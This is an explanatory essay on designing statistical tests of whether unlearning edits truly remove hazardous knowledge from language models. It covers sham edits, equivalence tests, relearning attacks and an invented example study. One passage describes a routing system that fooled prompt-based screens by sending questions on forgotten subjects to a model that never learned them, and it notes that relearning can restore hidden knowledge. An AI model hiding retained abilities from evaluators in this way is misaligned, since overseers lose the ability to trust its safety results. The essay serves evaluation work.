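When Chang and colleagues repeated one original training run from its own seed, they didn't get the same models. The correlation between the new and original models in which prompts worked was 0.84, barely above the 0.81 between models from different seeds. Two safety-trained copies of one base model had a correlation of 0.985. Edited and sham-edited copies of a base model are therefore probably closely matched, but a never-taught model is not, even if the developer trains it from the same seed, so a study needs several never-taught models.

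The number and kind of replicates depend on the claim. A claim about one released model doesn't require runs with other seeds, and its uncertainty comes from the choice of test questions. A claim that a procedure works on a particular base model requires several runs of the edit, and a claim about the procedure in general also requires several base models.

Collecting more data doesn't correct errors in how replies are marked. Chang and colleagues' automatic judge counted 52.8% of replies as non-refusals, but they put the figure at 27.8% after an audit of its labels. A tester should have people mark a sample of replies from each version of the model, since a judge may make different mistakes on different versions.

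### Giving every model the same questions

The variance formula assumes that each model answers its own random sample of questions. If all the models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers every score, and adding models doesn't reduce that error. But most of the error cancels when the tester subtracts one model's score from another's.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends doing the subtraction question by question:

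standard error = √(variance of the differences / n)

In an invented example, a base model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and a sham-edited copy answers 680. If the tester treats these as two separate samples, the 2-point difference has a standard error of 2.1 points and could easily be due to chance. But if the models disagree on only 60 questions, with the base model right on 40 and the copy right on 20, the paired difference has a standard error of 0.8 points, so the drop is 2.6 standard errors from zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general because they give a more powerful test without extra data.

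That result applies to those two models. To find out whether sham edits usually cause such a drop, the developer has to make several sham edits and calculate one difference for each. The developer can then estimate the standard error from the spread of those differences, just as Stewart-Oaten and colleagues did with one difference per sampling date.

Similar questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when accounting for groups of related questions, compared with 0.44 when treating every question as independent. A tester should likewise account for groups of WMDP questions that share a template or a fact when calculating standard errors, or keep only one question from each group.

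Randomness in the model's replies adds further noise. To reduce it, the tester can average several replies to each question or, if the answer is a single letter, use the probability the model gives to the correct letter. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, taking two replies instead of one lowers the variance by a third, and taking more can lower it by at most two-thirds. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variance between questions.

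### Why a non-significant difference proves little

Suppose an edited model scores 31% on 100 questions and a never-taught model scores 26%. The difference is 5 points with a standard error of about 6.4, so it isn't statistically significant. A developer could then report that no significant ability remains, even though the 95% confidence interval, about −7 to 17 points, is consistent with a lot of remaining knowledge. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could get one by asking fewer questions, because small tests often miss real differences.

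Environmental scientists faced the same problem when they had to show that something was harmless. Erickson and McDonald (1995), in *Tests for Bioequivalence of Control Media and Test Media*, pointed out that a toxicity experiment can fail to find an effect because it has too few replicates or imprecise measurements. They proposed equivalence tests, which drug regulators use to decide whether two formulations of a medicine act alike.

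McDonald and Erickson wrote in 1993 about using such tests to decide whether land damaged by people had been adequately reclaimed. The usual test presumes that the site is fine until the data show otherwise. The University of Idaho's *Assessing Site Reclamation* (2011), a set of course slides, recommends the opposite for a site known to be contaminated. Ecologists presume that the site is still contaminated until the data show that it has recovered.

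### Showing that a gap is small

An equivalence test needs a margin, D, which is the largest gap that would still count as no real difference. If d is the measured gap and s its standard error, the tester declares the two equivalent only if both of these hold:

(d + D)/s ≥ t

(D − d)/s ≥ t

Here t is the critical value for a one-sided test at the 5% level, about 1.7 for moderate samples. Both conditions hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −D and D.

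The University of Idaho's example shows how demanding this is. Five samples from a cleaned-up site and five from a control site differ by 9.5 grams of plant matter per metre, and the agreed margin is 10. The standard error is 3.85, and the site passes only if two ratios both exceed the critical t value of 1.86. The first is (10 + 9.5)/3.85 = 5.06, but the second is only (10 − 9.5)/3.85 = 0.13. The site therefore fails, even though the measured gap is within the margin. With so few samples, it would pass only if the measured gap were about 2.8 grams or less.

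Cole and McBride (2004), in *Assessing impacts of dredge spoil disposal using equivalence tests*, used such a test to study the effects of dumping 47,000 cubic metres of sand off New Plymouth, New Zealand. They counted animals and seaweed at six reef sites in the path of the sand and six farther away. The ordinary tests found no significant difference between the two groups, but the equivalence tests did not show that they were alike. They calculated that, with a margin of half a standard deviation, they would have needed 80 sites in each group for an 87% chance of showing equivalence, even if the sand had had no effect.

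For a model edit, the tester first assumes that the edited model still has the ability. The tester then measures the gap, which is the edited models' average score minus the never-taught models' average. An upper limit on the gap guards against leftover knowledge, and a lower limit guards against damage that pushes scores below those of never-taught models.

The number of models a study needs depends mostly on how much scores vary between seeds. Suppose the margin is 5 points and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 4. If the edit works perfectly, a study with 12 edited and 12 never-taught models has about an 80% chance of showing it. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, four of each are enough. Schwarz advises calculating power before the study, because calculating it afterwards provides no new information.

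Choosing the margin is a judgment that can't be made from statistics alone. The University of Idaho describes "how clean is clean enough" as a policy question for the owner, the regulator and the community to negotiate. For hazardous knowledge, the margin should ideally reflect how much extra help a leftover ability would give someone, but nobody can readily translate 5 points on WMDP into a level of danger. Yang and Yeung based their margin on how much retrained models differ from each other, which is easier to measure. Whatever the basis, the tester should choose the margin before seeing the results. Cole and McBride acknowledged that they chose theirs afterwards, because they didn't know of these tests when they designed their study.

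Yang and Yeung also measured how much the two standards of proof differ. Of their 820 edited models, 322 passed the screen, meaning the forgotten facts did not look significantly more familiar than facts no model had ever learned. Only 28% of those 322 were equivalent to never having learned the facts, within a margin of 0.93 nats. The median gap among the 322 was 1.93 nats, about twice the margin. Counting every model that passed the screen as a success would have overstated the number of successes more than threefold.

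### When a test can't reject anything

A test can also be too small to fail any model, however much knowledge the model retains. Yang and Yeung worked out when this happens for their screen, which ranks m facts targeted for unlearning among n never-learned facts by how much the model's loss on each has changed.

If forgetting is complete, the forgotten facts are equally likely to occupy any m of the m + n places in the ranking. The number of possible arrangements is

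C(m + n, m) = (m + n)! / (m! n!)

Evidence of remaining knowledge is strongest when all m forgotten facts rank as more familiar than the other n. This is one of C(m + n, m) possible arrangements, so the smallest P value the test can produce is 1/C(m + n, m).

A tester who screens K edited models at a significance level α must also allow for the number of tests. The correction that Yang and Yeung used rejects nothing unless the smallest P value is at most α/K. The test can therefore reject a model only if

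C(m + n, m) ≥ K/α

With 20 models and α = 0.05, each model's P value must be no higher than 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so the tester needs at least 400 arrangements. Four forgotten and four never-learned facts give only 70, so the smallest possible P value is 0.014, and the screen rejected none of the 820 models with that design. Four forgotten and 16 never-learned facts give 4,845 arrangements, and the same screen rejected 498.

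Eight never-learned facts would have been just enough, giving 495 arrangements. Adding them takes little work because the tester only has to run the models on more questions. To add forgotten facts, the developer has to teach and remove more, which changes the edit under study. Asking about the same four facts in more ways wouldn't have helped, because Yang and Yeung averaged the phrasings of each fact before ranking, so each fact counted once.

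Meeting the bound makes it possible for the test to reject a model, but not necessarily likely. The same arithmetic applies when a tester ranks whole models. The ranks can be divided between three edited and three never-taught models in 20 ways, so a one-sided test can reach P = 0.05 only if the two groups don't overlap.

### A complete study with invented numbers

Suppose that before using an unlearning method on a large model, a developer wants to know whether it removes facts or hides them. All the facts and figures in this study are invented.

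The developer continues training a one-billion-parameter model on ordinary text mixed with three sets of made-up facts: 900 about toxins, 900 about rivers and 400 about vitamins. Twelve runs with different seeds produce 12 base models. Another 12 runs leave out the toxin facts and produce the never-taught models. The developer then makes two copies of each base model. The edited copy unlearns the toxin facts, and the sham-edited copy unlearns the river facts with the same method and number of steps. The vitamin facts are the control task, and none of them appear in the edit's retain set.

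The developer randomly divides the toxin facts into 400 for relearning, 100 for choosing the relearning settings and 400 for the final test. As Deeb and Roger did, the developer uses plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for relearning and testing. This makes an edit that disrupted only one format less likely to pass.

Before editing anything, the developer writes down the rest of the plan:

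- The margin is 5 points. A pilot found a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds, which is why there are 12 models in each group.
- Every model, including the never-taught ones, relearns for the same number of steps. The developer tries several learning rates and picks the one that recovers the most on the 100 facts set aside for this.
- A colleague keeps the final questions sealed, and the developer scores them once before relearning and once after it.
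- The results lead to one of the verdicts in the next table.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Toxin scores fall no further after the real edit than after the sham, allowing for the vitamins | No specific effect |
| They fall further, but remain more than 5 points above the never-taught models' | Partial forgetting |
| They are equivalent to the never-taught models' before relearning, but more than 5 points higher after it | Hidden |
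| They are equivalent both before and after relearning | No remaining knowledge above the margin found |
| Anything else, including intervals too wide to decide | Undecided |

Writing the rules down first prevents the developer from changing the margin or dropping an awkward comparison. Yang and Yeung fixed the rules for their revised standard before running the analysis, and used their sealed phrasings only once. They also intend to publish a cryptographic hash of the phrasings, a short code that lets others check that nobody changed them. Their standard allowed a result of "uncertified", as in the last row of the table. Without that option, a study that was too small would have to count as either a success or a failure.

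The results are average accuracies over 12 models, in per cent. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Toxins before relearning | Toxins after | Vitamins before | Vitamins after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 80 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Sham-edited | 77 | 79 | 78 | 78 |
| Edited | 28 | 61 | 74 | 76 |
| Never taught | 27 | 29 | 80 | 79 |

**Was the drop specific?** The real edit lowered the toxin score by 52 points and the vitamin score by 6, a difference of 46. The sham edit lowered them by 3 and 2, a difference of 1, so the estimated effect specific to toxins is −45 points. The developer calculates this contrast separately for each of the 12 base models. If the 12 values have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error is 5/√12 = 1.4, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −48 to −42. The edit clearly had an effect specific to toxins, though it also did some damage to the vitamin score.

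Before relearning, the edited models scored 1 point higher than the never-taught models. With 12 models in each group and a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of the gap is 4 × √(2/12) = 1.6 points. The 90% confidence interval runs from −1.8 to 3.8, which is inside the equivalence margin, so the edited models match the never-taught ones on this test. A developer who stopped here, without testing relearning, would conclude that the method had removed the facts.

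**Did relearning bring the facts back?** On toxin facts that weren't in the relearning set, the edited models gained 33 points and the never-taught models gained 2, a relearning contrast of 31 points. The edited models also finished 32 points above the never-taught models, so repairs to damaged models can't explain the result. The base models finished 52 points above the never-taught models, so the edited models recovered about 62% of the base models' advantage (32/52). If the 32-point gap has a standard error of 2 points, its 90% confidence interval runs from about 29 to 35, far outside the margin.

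The verdict is "hidden" because most of the knowledge was still in the weights, even though the edited models had passed a fairly strict test before relearning.

If the edited models had finished at 31%, with the same spread between seeds, the final gap would have been 2 points, with an interval of −0.8 to 4.8. The developer could then have concluded that this amount of relearning uncovered no remaining knowledge above 5 points. They would still have needed to try other attacks, and the result would have applied only to newly taught facts in a small model. Requiring an edit to pass several tests needs no correction for multiple testing, because it makes a false success less likely. A correction is needed when a developer runs the study on ten methods and announces the best one.

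The developer usually can't train never-taught copies of the large model itself. The rest of the study is still possible, and relearning can still show that the edit hid knowledge. But without those copies, an equivalence test has no measured target, so the developer can't confirm that the edit removed the knowledge.

### Testing again after each update

A verdict applies only to the weights that the developer tested. Fine-tuning them later, even on harmless text, can bring hidden knowledge back, and so can storing them at lower precision.

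Each update is a new intervention, and the edited model is its baseline. Suppose the developer in the invented study gives the edited and never-taught models the same training on computer code. The toxin score of the edited models rises from 28% to 39%, and that of the never-taught models from 27% to 28%. The edited models gained 10 points more than the never-taught models, so ordinary product work has begun to undo the edit. If the never-taught models had also gained 11 points, the likely explanation would be that the update made every model better at guessing.

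Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If a company releases an update every month and tests each one for any rise in hazardous ability at the 5% level, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the tests are independent (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46). The plan should specify in advance how the company will respond to an alarm, for example by running a second test on questions kept in reserve. Reserve questions also help because developers who see the same test every month may start to tune the model to it.

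### What can an outsider do without the weights?

An outsider who can only send prompts can still run part of the study:

1. Write the questions, the marking rule and the margin down before the company changes the model.
2. Put the same questions to the old and new versions on the same days, while both are available, and keep the raw replies.
3. Include questions on neighbouring harmless subjects, and put all the questions to another company's model as well. If possible, choose one with a fixed, downloadable version.
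4. Count refusals separately from wrong answers, and try rewordings, translations and repeated sampling on both versions.

If the new version scores lower on hazardous questions, while its scores on neighbouring subjects and the other model's scores change little, the company's update probably caused the drop. The outsider can't tell which part of the update caused it, and usually can't make a sham edit to find out. If the company sells fine-tuning as a service, the outsider may be able to run a relearning test within the company's limits on training data.

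Even a perfect result on prompt-based tests can't establish that the knowledge is gone. Yang and Yeung built a system that sent any question naming a forgotten subject to the original model, which had never learned the facts, and every other question to a model that still knew them all. Their screen detected this in 35 of 45 cases because the two models responded differently to unfamiliar facts, but the system passed in the other 10. A company could have good reasons to send hazardous questions to a weaker model, and an outsider could mistake this for unlearning.

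Some independent evaluators gained much closer access in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic said it could require narrow redactions in their reports but not veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessors work inside the company within an agreed scope. Such assessors could, where the scope allows, ask for the sham edits and relearning runs that other outsiders can't make, and check that the company set its plan before it saw the results.
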